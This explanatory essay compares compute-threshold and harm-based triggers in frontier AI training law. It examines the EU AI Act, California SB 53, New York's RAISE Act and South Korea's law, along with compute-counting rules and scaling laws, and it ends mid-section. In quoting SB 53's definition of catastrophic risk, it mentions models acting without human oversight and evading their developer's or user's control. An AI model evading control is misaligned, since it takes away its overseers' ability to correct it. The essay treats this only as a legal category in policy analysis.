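# What frontier AI training law should regulate: compute thresholds or protected goods

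## What is the difference between regulating an object and protecting a good?

Frontier AI training law is the body of statutes, regulations and bills that put duties on companies while they build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Such a law can define what it applies to in two ways. It can name a regulated object, a thing whose presence makes the law apply, such as a training run above some size, a model, a company or an activity. Or it can start from a protected good, the interest the law exists to secure, such as public safety or freedom from concentrated power, and impose duties on anyone who puts that good at risk. The same choice arises in many older fields of law.

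### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the network text, and the network predicts each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word). Software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of fragments, the network can continue almost any text plausibly and has learned a good deal of fact, grammar and programming.

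Reinforcement learning comes later. The developer gives the model tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a broken program, and has it make many attempts at each. A person, another model, or an answer-checking program grades each attempt. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of current systems' ability to reason at length and use tools comes from this stage.

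Both stages consist of arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of it, such as one addition or one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a run, and it measures how large the run was. Lawmakers write these totals as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performed 10^15 operations every second would need about 3,200 years to complete 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about 116 days. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, or above which the law presumes that they should. It needs a rule for which operations count. For example, reinforcement learning makes the model generate many attempts, and the rule has to specify whether the arithmetic behind those attempts is included.

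### The parts of a statute

Most regulatory statutes have five parts: a purpose, a trigger (who or what the law covers), a duty (what those people must do), a penalty, and a power to amend, which lets a minister or an agency change the details without a new act of the legislature. Road traffic law, for example, exists to keep people alive on the roads. It covers anyone who drives a motor vehicle in public and requires them to stay under the speed limit and drive with reasonable care. Drivers who fail to do so pay fines or lose their licences, and the highway authority can change the limit on a given street.

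*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides coverage further, into what the law regulates, whom, where and from when. The debate over compute is mostly about what to regulate, though a proposal to cover companies above a certain revenue shifts it to whom to regulate.

Nearly every statute names both an object and a good. Traffic law, for example, names the motor vehicle and human life. A statute built on a compute threshold will probably cite public safety in its opening section, and a statute built on safety must still specify that it concerns AI training, so what a law mentions does little to distinguish the two approaches. People disagree about whether the object or the good determines if the law covers a given developer, if that developer has broken it, and when the law needs revising. The answer may differ for each question. For drivers, the vehicle determines coverage,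 while the duty of reasonable care makes breach depend on the danger to other people.

### One clause, two versions

Suppose a legislature wants some training to go ahead only after an independent safety review. Call the review X. The drafter could write either of these:

> *Compute clause.* No person shall carry out a training run above 10^26 FLOP without X.
>
> *Danger clause.* No person shall carry out training that endangers the public without X.

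Under the compute clause, a developer must calculate before the run how much computation it plans to use. Its engineers have already done this, because they had to rent or build the machines. The danger clause requires the developer to forecast, before the model exists, what it will be able to do, who will get hold of it and whether the safeguards will hold. The clause also requires a safety review only if the training endangers the public, but the developer would have to carry out something like that review to find out whether it does.

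To enforce the compute clause, a regulator needs to know which companies have run large training jobs, and it can check logs, chip counts and electricity use. Its staff don't need to understand pathogens or computer intrusion. To enforce the danger clause, the regulator must judge for itself what a model can do, so it needs people who can test models and a right of access to the models. It must also monitor developers of every size, because the clause doesn't exempt small ones.

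The judge's task differs just as much. Under the compute clause, the judge must decide two questions of fact, whether the run exceeded 10^26 FLOP and whether the developer completed X. Experts may disagree about the count, but they are disagreeing about a quantity. Under the danger clause, the judge must decide how much risk counts as endangering, whether to go by what the developer knew at the time or by what emerged later, and how far the developer is responsible for later misuse by others. Courts routinely decide such questions in cases against careless drivers and factory owners, but AI training would have few precedents until the first cases were decided. In the United States, a bare danger clause might also run into the vagueness doctrine. Schuett cites the Supreme Court's 1926 statement that a law violates due process if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its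 meaning".

### Rules and standards

The compute clause is what lawyers call a rule, and the danger clause is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by whether lawmakers settle the law's content before people act or a court settles it afterwards. A legislature that writes a rule works out what the law permits once, and everyone else can look up the answer. If it writes a standard instead, it avoids this work, but each person then has to predict what a court would decide, and each court has to decide it.

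To compare the cost of a rule with that of a standard, let F be the extra cost of researching and writing the rule, r the cost of applying it to one case, s the cost of working out the standard in one case, and n the number of cases. The rule is cheaper when F + nr < ns, or n > F/(s − r). If the rule costs a million dollars to write, and a case costs $10,000 under the rule and $60,000 under the standard, the rule starts to save money after the twentieth case. Rules therefore save money when the same conduct recurs often, which is Kaplow's main practical point. Driving too fast recurs millions of times a day, so it would make no sense to litigate each instance from scratch.

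Frontier training is nothing like that. A handful of companies do it, and each run differs from the last, which weakens the case for elaborate rules. But Kaplow's comparison counts every occasion on which someone needs to know where they stand, whether or not it ends in court. The thousands of developers far below 10^26 FLOP can tell from the compute clause in a minute, and that saving strengthens the case for a rule. The case is weaker if the rule doesn't last, because F is then no longer a one-off cost, and a threshold that needs fresh research every two years incurs it each time.

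*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how finely a law separates cases from when it gets its content. People tend to conflate the two, but rules can be complex, as tax codes are. A critic who finds the 10^26 compute threshold crude is objecting to its simplicity, and a more detailed rule might satisfy him, perhaps one with a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. More detail wouldn't satisfy a critic who thinks nobody can know in advance which models will be dangerous, because his objection is to when the law gets its content.

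In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why even a sensible rule will sometimes give the wrong result. His best-known example is a restaurant that bans dogs because they disturb customers. The generalisation is sound enough, but the rule also excludes a placid spaniel and, as worded, would admit a bear. Schauer argues that a rule must bind even in such cases to count as a rule. A manager who admits every quiet dog has in effect replaced the ban on dogs with a ban on disturbances.

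The same goes for AI. Suppose a company trains a harmless weather model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and skips the review. It has broken the compute clause. A court that excuses the company because nobody was in danger is applying the test from the danger clause to the compute clause.

### Counting a line's mistakes

In a clause like this, training compute is a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for what the law is meant to address. A definition that relies on a proxy can be over-inclusive, in Schuett's sense, if it covers cases that need no regulation given the law's objective, or under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that should be covered.

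Imagine ten models, numbered from the largest training compute to the smallest. Models 1, 3 and 7 are dangerous and the other seven are harmless. A line that covers the top four catches models 1 and 3. It also catches models 2 and 4 for no good reason, and it misses model 7, which is small and dangerous. That makes two needless inclusions and one miss. The lawmaker can move the line:

| Models the line covers | Dangerous models caught | Needless inclusions | Misses |
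|---|---|---|---|
| Top two | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Top four | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Top seven | 3 | 4 | 0 |

No position of the line gives zero in both of the last columns, and none could unless ranking the models by compute also separated the dangerous ones from the harmless ones. The best place for the line depends on how burdensome X is. Four needless inclusions hardly matter if X is a form that takes an afternoon, but they might prevent four useful products from being built if X is a year of licensing. Moving the line from the top four to the top seven adds models 5, 6 and 7, so it requires three more reviews to reach one dangerous model. That is worthwhile if the harm the review would avert outweighs the burden of three reviews, which may well be true for harms on the scale that worries legislators.

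As written, the danger clause is more accurate than any row of the table, since it covers the three dangerous models and nothing else. But someone has to identify those models. Suppose the available tests detect two of the three and raise a false alarm on two of the seven harmless ones. The clause would then cover two models needlessly and miss one, the same result as the line at four. Under the danger clause, these mistakes occur in applying the law rather than in its text. That makes them harder to count, but a regulator can correct them one at a time without waiting for the legislature.

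The toy case also makes the compute clause look better than it is, because it assumes developers don't change their behavior in response. In a 2023 summary of workshops on how to regulate frontier AI, Toner and Fist point to American financial law, which requires banks to report transactions above $10,000. Many people and businesses responded by splitting large transactions into smaller ones. The developer of model 3, which is not far above the compute threshold, would have a similar reason to find a creative way of counting its compute. If it succeeded, the number of misses would rise from one to two even though the threshold hadn't changed.

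All these scores depend on which good the law is meant to protect. A legislator worried about concentrated power might mark three different models as dangerous, or might think that models are the wrong things to count. A threshold that works well for public safety could then work badly for limiting concentrated power, and vice versa.

### Technology as a target

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has spent two decades questioning whether new technologies need special laws, as we have so far assumed AI training does. Her *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003) observes that all conduct is already subject to law, whatever device a person uses. Killing someone with a new machine is murder, just as it is with bare hands. She argues that most new technologies don't require the law to catch up. *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013) discusses the problems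 with "technology" as a regulatory target. The reasons for regulating, such as harm to third parties or a failing market, aren't specific to any technology, so a law that targets a technology tends to fit those reasons poorly.

Bennett Moses (2007) leaves room for some new law. *Recurring Dilemmas* sorts the legal problems that follow technological change into four kinds: new conduct may need its own rules, it may be unclear how old rules apply, old rules may cover too much or too little, and old rules may become obsolete. A supporter of the compute clause can argue that frontier training belongs to the first kind, since nobody was doing it at anything like the present scale before about 2020. But the clause would itself be tied to the technology of the year it was drafted, so it too could cover too much or too little, or become obsolete.

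*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes much further and defends leaving the matter to general law, which judges adapt case by case. It argues that technology forecasts are unreliable and that early statutes have hidden drawbacks, including biased enforcement and capture of the regulator by the industry. The point about forecasts is a serious objection to writing a number into an act. But judges adapt the law when someone brings them a dispute, which is usually after the harm, and legislatures would want to prevent the harms behind most frontier AI bills from happening at all.

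Anyone drafting a statute needs a way to judge its definitions. Schuett derives six requirements from European and American legal principles and from good legislative practice. A definition of scope must not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, and it must be precise. It should also be understandable to people without expert knowledge, easy to apply with information that is usually available, and flexible enough to survive technical progress. He finds that existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" fail the first three requirements, and concludes that lawmakers should not use the term to set a law's scope. He rejects the reply that courts deal with vague words every day, because relying on courts only passes the same problem to a different institution.

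He would have lawmakers start with the risk they want to reduce and then define its main causes: the technical approach (how developers make the system), the application (what people use it for) and the capability (what it can do). All three do well on precision and practicability, but none captures every risky system by itself, and only applications avoid over-inclusion. He therefore recommends combining them. For example, a law could cover facial recognition systems that police use and that developers build with a particular learning method. This is a compromise between the two designs, because the drafter chooses objects according to the good to be protected and then uses them to define whom the law covers.

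Schuett did not score compute, but his tests are easy to apply to the two clauses. The compute clause is practicable, and it is precise once it has a counting rule. However, "FLOP" is not an everyday term, and a fixed number may become outdated as technology advances. The danger clause is very flexible and uses plain English, but it is imprecise. It is also impracticable because, before training, nobody has the information needed to apply it.

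The word "frontier" has the same ambiguity. Toner and Fist distinguish models at or beyond the current cutting edge from models above some level of risk. The cutting edge moves, so a model can leave the first category merely because others overtake it, while a fixed level of risk covers more and more models that are far behind the state of the art. They think the cutting edge is the more feasible basis for regulation, mainly because it would show governments where the uncertainty is greatest, and they add that the regulator must have authority to update the criteria regularly. An agency that can change the 10^26 threshold needs to know what purpose the change should serve. If the statute requires it to keep covering the models that endanger the public, the protected good determines how the threshold is revised, even though the law's coverage depends entirely on a number.

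## What do current laws and bills take as their object?

Most laws and bills on frontier training cover a model, or the company behind it, once training compute passes a threshold, usually 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report to the federal government any model they trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including how they protected its weights (the trained parameters) and how it performed in safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the figure remains in state law and abroad.

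| Law | Trigger | Counting rule | Protected good | Main duty | Who may change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier (since August 2025) | General-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities"; the Act presumes these above 10^25 | All compute that adds to the model's capabilities before deployment | Health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | The Commission, by delegated act |
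| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developer of a model above 10^26; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Life, bodily safety and property | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish reports on new models; report incidents | The legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Integer or floating-point operations used in training | As in California | Much as in California | The legislature; a new state office makes rules under the Act |
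| South Korea AI Basic Act (since January 2026) | AI system above 10^26 | Cumulative training compute | People's rights, dignity and safety | Identify, assess and reduce risks; monitor and respond to incidents | The government, by presidential decree |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Model above 10^26, or above 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | Integer or floating-point operations used in training | National defence, critical infrastructure | Report to the federal government | The Secretary of Commerce |

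### Europe's two numbers

The EU AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. The lower tier covers any model that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because many small developers would have to apply this standard to themselves, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test, under which a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because that is typical of a model with about a billion parameters and a lot of training data. The eight small models it examined had used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

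But the Commission will disregard the compute figure whenever it conflicts with the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, so the figure is hardly a rule in Schauer's sense. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech. It exceeds the rough threshold of 10^23 but falls outside the Act because transcription is a narrow task. The Act also covers a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP if it proves to be general.

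Providers in this tier must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from some of the documentation requirements. The tier covers many companies. The Commission's AI Office sent formal information requests to more than 30 that had not published detailed summaries on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

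The upper tier covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to these models' high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through what other companies build on the models.

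The upper tier of the EU AI Act regulates models by capability and uses compute as evidence of it. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act targets the cutting edge rather than a fixed level of risk, a distinction drawn by Toner and Fist. The Commission's guidelines confirm that it expects the bar for "high-impact" to rise as models improve, but the 10^25 figure does not rise automatically.

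### Rebuttal and designation

The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Because developers allocate their machines well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run starts, so the deadline can pass before the model is trained. The notice must state the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 must keep tracking the total, because later training can raise the same model above that threshold.

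With the notice, the provider may argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. The provider must produce the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It can offer benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time and considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold.

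A provider can't avoid the duties by showing that it has good safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. Filing an argument doesn't suspend the duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition and end only if the Commission accepts the argument and informs the provider. Even then, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

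The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when no provider has notified it, even if the model falls below 10^25 floating-point operations. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The first four criteria in Annex XIII, as reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the training compute (or stand-ins such as cost and energy use) and the kinds of input and output. The remaining criteria cover capabilities and reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask for reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

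Rebuttal addresses the objection that a compute threshold alone covers some models it shouldn't, and designation addresses the objection that it misses others it should cover. Both depend on the Commission having the staff and evidence to judge individual models, although the threshold was meant to avoid that work.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary so that it reflects the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block but don't have to pass. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note that prioritised a review of the compute threshold over work on the systemic-risk criteria. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported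 that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act, but the consolidated text of that date still sets the threshold at 10^25. Six days later, the Commission gained the power to fine the providers of these models, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes.

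### What counts towards the total

The Commission's guidelines offer two ways to estimate training compute. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second and U the share of that speed the developer achieves. Twenty thousand chips with a peak of 10^15, running at 40 per cent, perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second and need about 72 days to reach 5 × 10^25. The second method starts from the model. For the common type of large language model in which every parameter takes part in every step,

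C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of text fragments in training. A model with 400 billion parameters and 21 trillion fragments comes to about 5 × 10^25 as well.

Either formula requires deciding which activities to include, and the general principle is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This covers pretraining, fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training, unless that text is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same logic, the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning would seem to count, including the bad ones. Compute used to train a separate model to grade those attempts does not count.

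Developers can leave tests, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and failed experiments that helped the final model only through what staff learned out of the compute total. The largest exclusion concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model's total includes the compute used to generate those outputs, if they aren't public, but not the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore fall well under 10^25 while having much of the capability of a far larger one, and the Commission would have to designate it for it to count as a model with systemic risk.

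The guidelines also allow an error of 30 per cent either way. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Some error is unavoidable when developers estimate compute before a training run, but it makes the threshold less precise than it looks in the statute.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses one sentence to explain how to count training compute. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The bill doesn't mention synthetic data, discarded samples or grader models, so two careful engineers could defend different totals for the same model.

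### When someone else modifies the model

Under the AI Act, a model remains the same model however many times its original developer changes it. Companies often adapt models that others have trained. The Commission's guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if its change is significant, and the indicative test is whether the change used more than a third of the original training compute.

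The fraction makes sense because compute depends on parameters as well as data. Training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same documents, so a fixed number would catch trivial changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones. If the original model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a modifier becomes a provider above roughly 1.7 × 10^25. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the test becomes a third of the threshold for the model's tier. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24, a fifth of the figure in the example.

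The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently be that large. If a modification is that large and the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier takes on the upper tier's duties. The modifier's documentation only has to cover the change.

### California, New York and South Korea

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers "frontier developers", meaning people or companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started training one and intend to use that many. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

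All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a new frontier model, covering, for example, its intended uses and restrictions. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and summarise their assessments when they release a model. By default, they must also report to the state every three months on risks from using their models internally. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation.

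The Act defines catastrophic risk with numbers. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
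- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Information that people can already get in much the same form from other sources doesn't count, and neither does lawful activity by the federal government.

This definition covers only the risks of a frontier developer's frontier model, so what counts as a catastrophic risk depends on which models the Act regulates. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP poses no catastrophic risk in the Act's sense, even if it could walk somebody through making a pathogen. The legislature evidently knew this, because it accepts in one of its findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

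Earlier drafts of SB 53 had a broader scope. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators addressed opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covers. The Department of Technology now recommends new definitions each year, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the legislature has to adopt them. By contrast, the EU regulator can change its compute threshold without new legislation.

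New York similarly narrowed its law. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the RAISE Act as first passed defined a frontier model by two requirements: 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, which closed the gap left by the EU's counting rule. A company was a "large developer" if it had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute in total.

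Governor Hochul approved that version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments replaced the spending test for large developers with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The final Act applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of catastrophic risk follows California's (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). Unlike California's law, it gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI statute, SB 315.

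South Korea's AI Basic Act requires safety measures for systems whose cumulative training compute passes a threshold set by presidential decree. The decree sets it at 10^26. Because the executive can revise this threshold alone, it is the easiest of the current ones to change.

### Proposals

The competing proposals in Washington include the draft Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and a draft bill from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's draft combines the European compute threshold of 10^25 operations with a test of the developer's revenue or research spending, so a small firm or a university with one large model could fall outside the law.

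Bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across the board, take as their object a capability that no regulator can inspect in advance. Enforcing such a ban before harm occurs requires a measurable criterion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for halting the race to superintelligence, drafted a treaty in November 2025 that uses compute for this purpose. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The second cap matters because developers could otherwise keep improving the many capable models that already exist without starting a large run.

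The cap on training runs is a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a hundredth of California's threshold of 10^26. Exceeding the cap is a violation, whereas exceeding either threshold only places duties on the developer.

### One model under three texts

Suppose a company with $200 million in annual revenue plans to train a language model using 5 × 10^25 FLOP and sell access to it in Europe and California.

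In Europe, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the 10^25 threshold, which probably means before training starts. It must then evaluate the model, test it against hostile use, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on. Fines can reach the higher of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and €15 million, which for a company this size is €15 million. The company could try to rebut the presumption. Training at five times the threshold counts against it, but the model is compared with the most advanced models of the day, so the company has a respectable case if those are far more capable.

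Under California's SB 53, the company has no obligations because its model was trained with half the threshold amount of compute. This would be true even if its revenue were $50 billion. If it adds 6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning a year later, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. The company then becomes a frontier developer of the smaller kind, which must produce short reports and report incidents but does not need a framework. If it had intended the second stage from the outset, it would have been a frontier developer from the start of training.

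The Act is less clear when a second company does the extra training. The model exceeds the threshold because the count includes the original run. But the Act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, and each company has used only about half, so on a natural reading neither is covered. A court could attribute the original run to the second company, but the same reasoning might also cover a start-up that made a small material modification to somebody else's frontier model. Under the EU's one-third rule, the second company is a provider and the start-up isn't.

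The model was trained with five times the compute threshold in Anthropic's draft, so whether the draft covers its developer depends on the company's finances. Two developers could therefore train identical models, and only the richer one would have duties under the draft.

### Which goods the texts name

The American state laws protect against death, injury, and very large property losses. The EU's AI Act adds fundamental rights and society as a whole, and its general aims include democracy and the rule of law. South Korea's statute refers to people's rights and dignity, alongside national competitiveness.

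None of the laws in the table names concentrated power as something to guard against. California's Act comes closest, with a finding that greater transparency "can also advance accountability, competition, and public trust", but none of its main duties depends on competition. The reason stated in the findings for sparing smaller firms is to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, so the $500 million threshold is probably not meant to measure corporate power.

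EU law comes closest in substance to addressing businesses' dependence on a model. Its definition of systemic risk includes significant market effects that result from a model's reach, so the Commission could designate a model as posing systemic risk partly because many businesses depend on it. The provider would then have the usual duties of evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security, but it could meet them all without giving up any of those customers.

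## Why would a lawmaker choose training compute?

Lawmakers use training compute because it roughly indicates what a model can do, and because a regulator can learn the figure early and cheaply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) both make this case at length, though they are not independent, since Lennart Heim is an author of both. Both say that compute tends to rise with a model's abilities. Developers can count it and know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure. A developer can't easily cut it without getting a worse model, and most small developers can't afford enough of it to come under the law.

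### Scaling laws

The link with ability rests on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They relate the size of a run to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (not the Kaplan who wrote on rules and standards), found that loss falls along a power law as developers add parameters, data or compute. For compute, the law has the form

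L = k × C^(−a)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and k and a are constants estimated from experiments. If a is 0.05, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by 11 per cent again. The returns to smaller increases are modest. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), doubling the model or the dataset lowers the loss by only a few per cent.

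This is a good reason to write thresholds as powers of ten. With the same value of a, the EU's 30 per cent margin of error changes the expected loss by little more than 1 per cent. A slightly wrong count hardly affects how well the threshold predicts ability, though it may matter a great deal to a company close to the threshold.

Compute also reflects both model size and the amount of training data in a single number. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) estimated the best split. By one of its methods, a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20 billion text fragments, which takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and a model with 10 billion parameters on about 220 billion fragments, which takes 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten times the parameters therefore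 calls for about ten times the data and a hundred times the compute. A threshold based on parameters alone would miss a developer who trained a small model on far more text.

### The count for Llama 3.1 405B

The second of the Commission's two methods for estimating compute multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training fragments, then by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment. One multiplication and one addition go into making the prediction, and about four more operations go into working out how to adjust the parameter. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, uses this as the standard approximation. For models that use only some of their parameters on each fragment, it counts only the active ones.

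Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion fragments, so the formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) reports the same total for pretraining. The run used up to 16,384 chips, each performing about 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate, pretraining would take about 67 days without interruption.

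The total is 3.8 times the EU threshold and 38 per cent of California's. If a company repeated the run today and sold the model in both places, the model would subject it to the upper tier's duties in Europe but to none in California.

The smaller models in the family illustrate the correlation. The table lists the formula's result for each, along with its percentage scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

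| Model | Approximate pretraining compute | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 × 10^23 | 48.3 | 51.9 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 × 10^24 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 51.1 |

The models trained with more compute scored higher on all three tests. But these models come from one developer with one set of methods, and size predicts scores less well across developers. In the same comparison, Nvidia's Nemotron 4, with 340 billion parameters, scored 41.1 on MATH, well below the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Heim and Koessler claim a direct relationship between compute and ability only for a given architecture and training algorithm.

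### From loss to danger

Legislatures worry about harm, which is only indirectly linked to compute. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Loss follows compute quite smoothly. Capabilities follow loss less smoothly, partly because some tests give credit only for exactly right answers, which makes steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

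Combining the three correlations makes the link between compute and risk weaker still. If each were 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and warn that it may become a worse one.

Work done after pretraining further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that techniques such as fine-tuning and better prompting can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler would still count only pretraining compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent to the total, and that developers would otherwise have to recount after every small change. The EU and California both count more than pretraining,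 which looks like the better choice given the growing role of reinforcement learning.

There is less evidence for specialised biological models. Heim and Koessler found little research on scaling laws for tools that predict protein structures, where the quality of the data matters more. Such tools also need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to cover them could cover many laboratories. The 2023 executive order set its lower threshold of 10^23 only for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Pistillo and colleagues note that a developer could have mixed every known protein sequence into a larger general dataset and still avoided that threshold.

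### Before the model exists

A law on training, unlike a law on release, has to impose duties before inspectors have a finished model to test. Its trigger must therefore depend on something the developer knows in advance, and training compute meets that condition. Pistillo and colleagues cite Recital 112 of the EU AI Act, which states that providers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the compute threshold.

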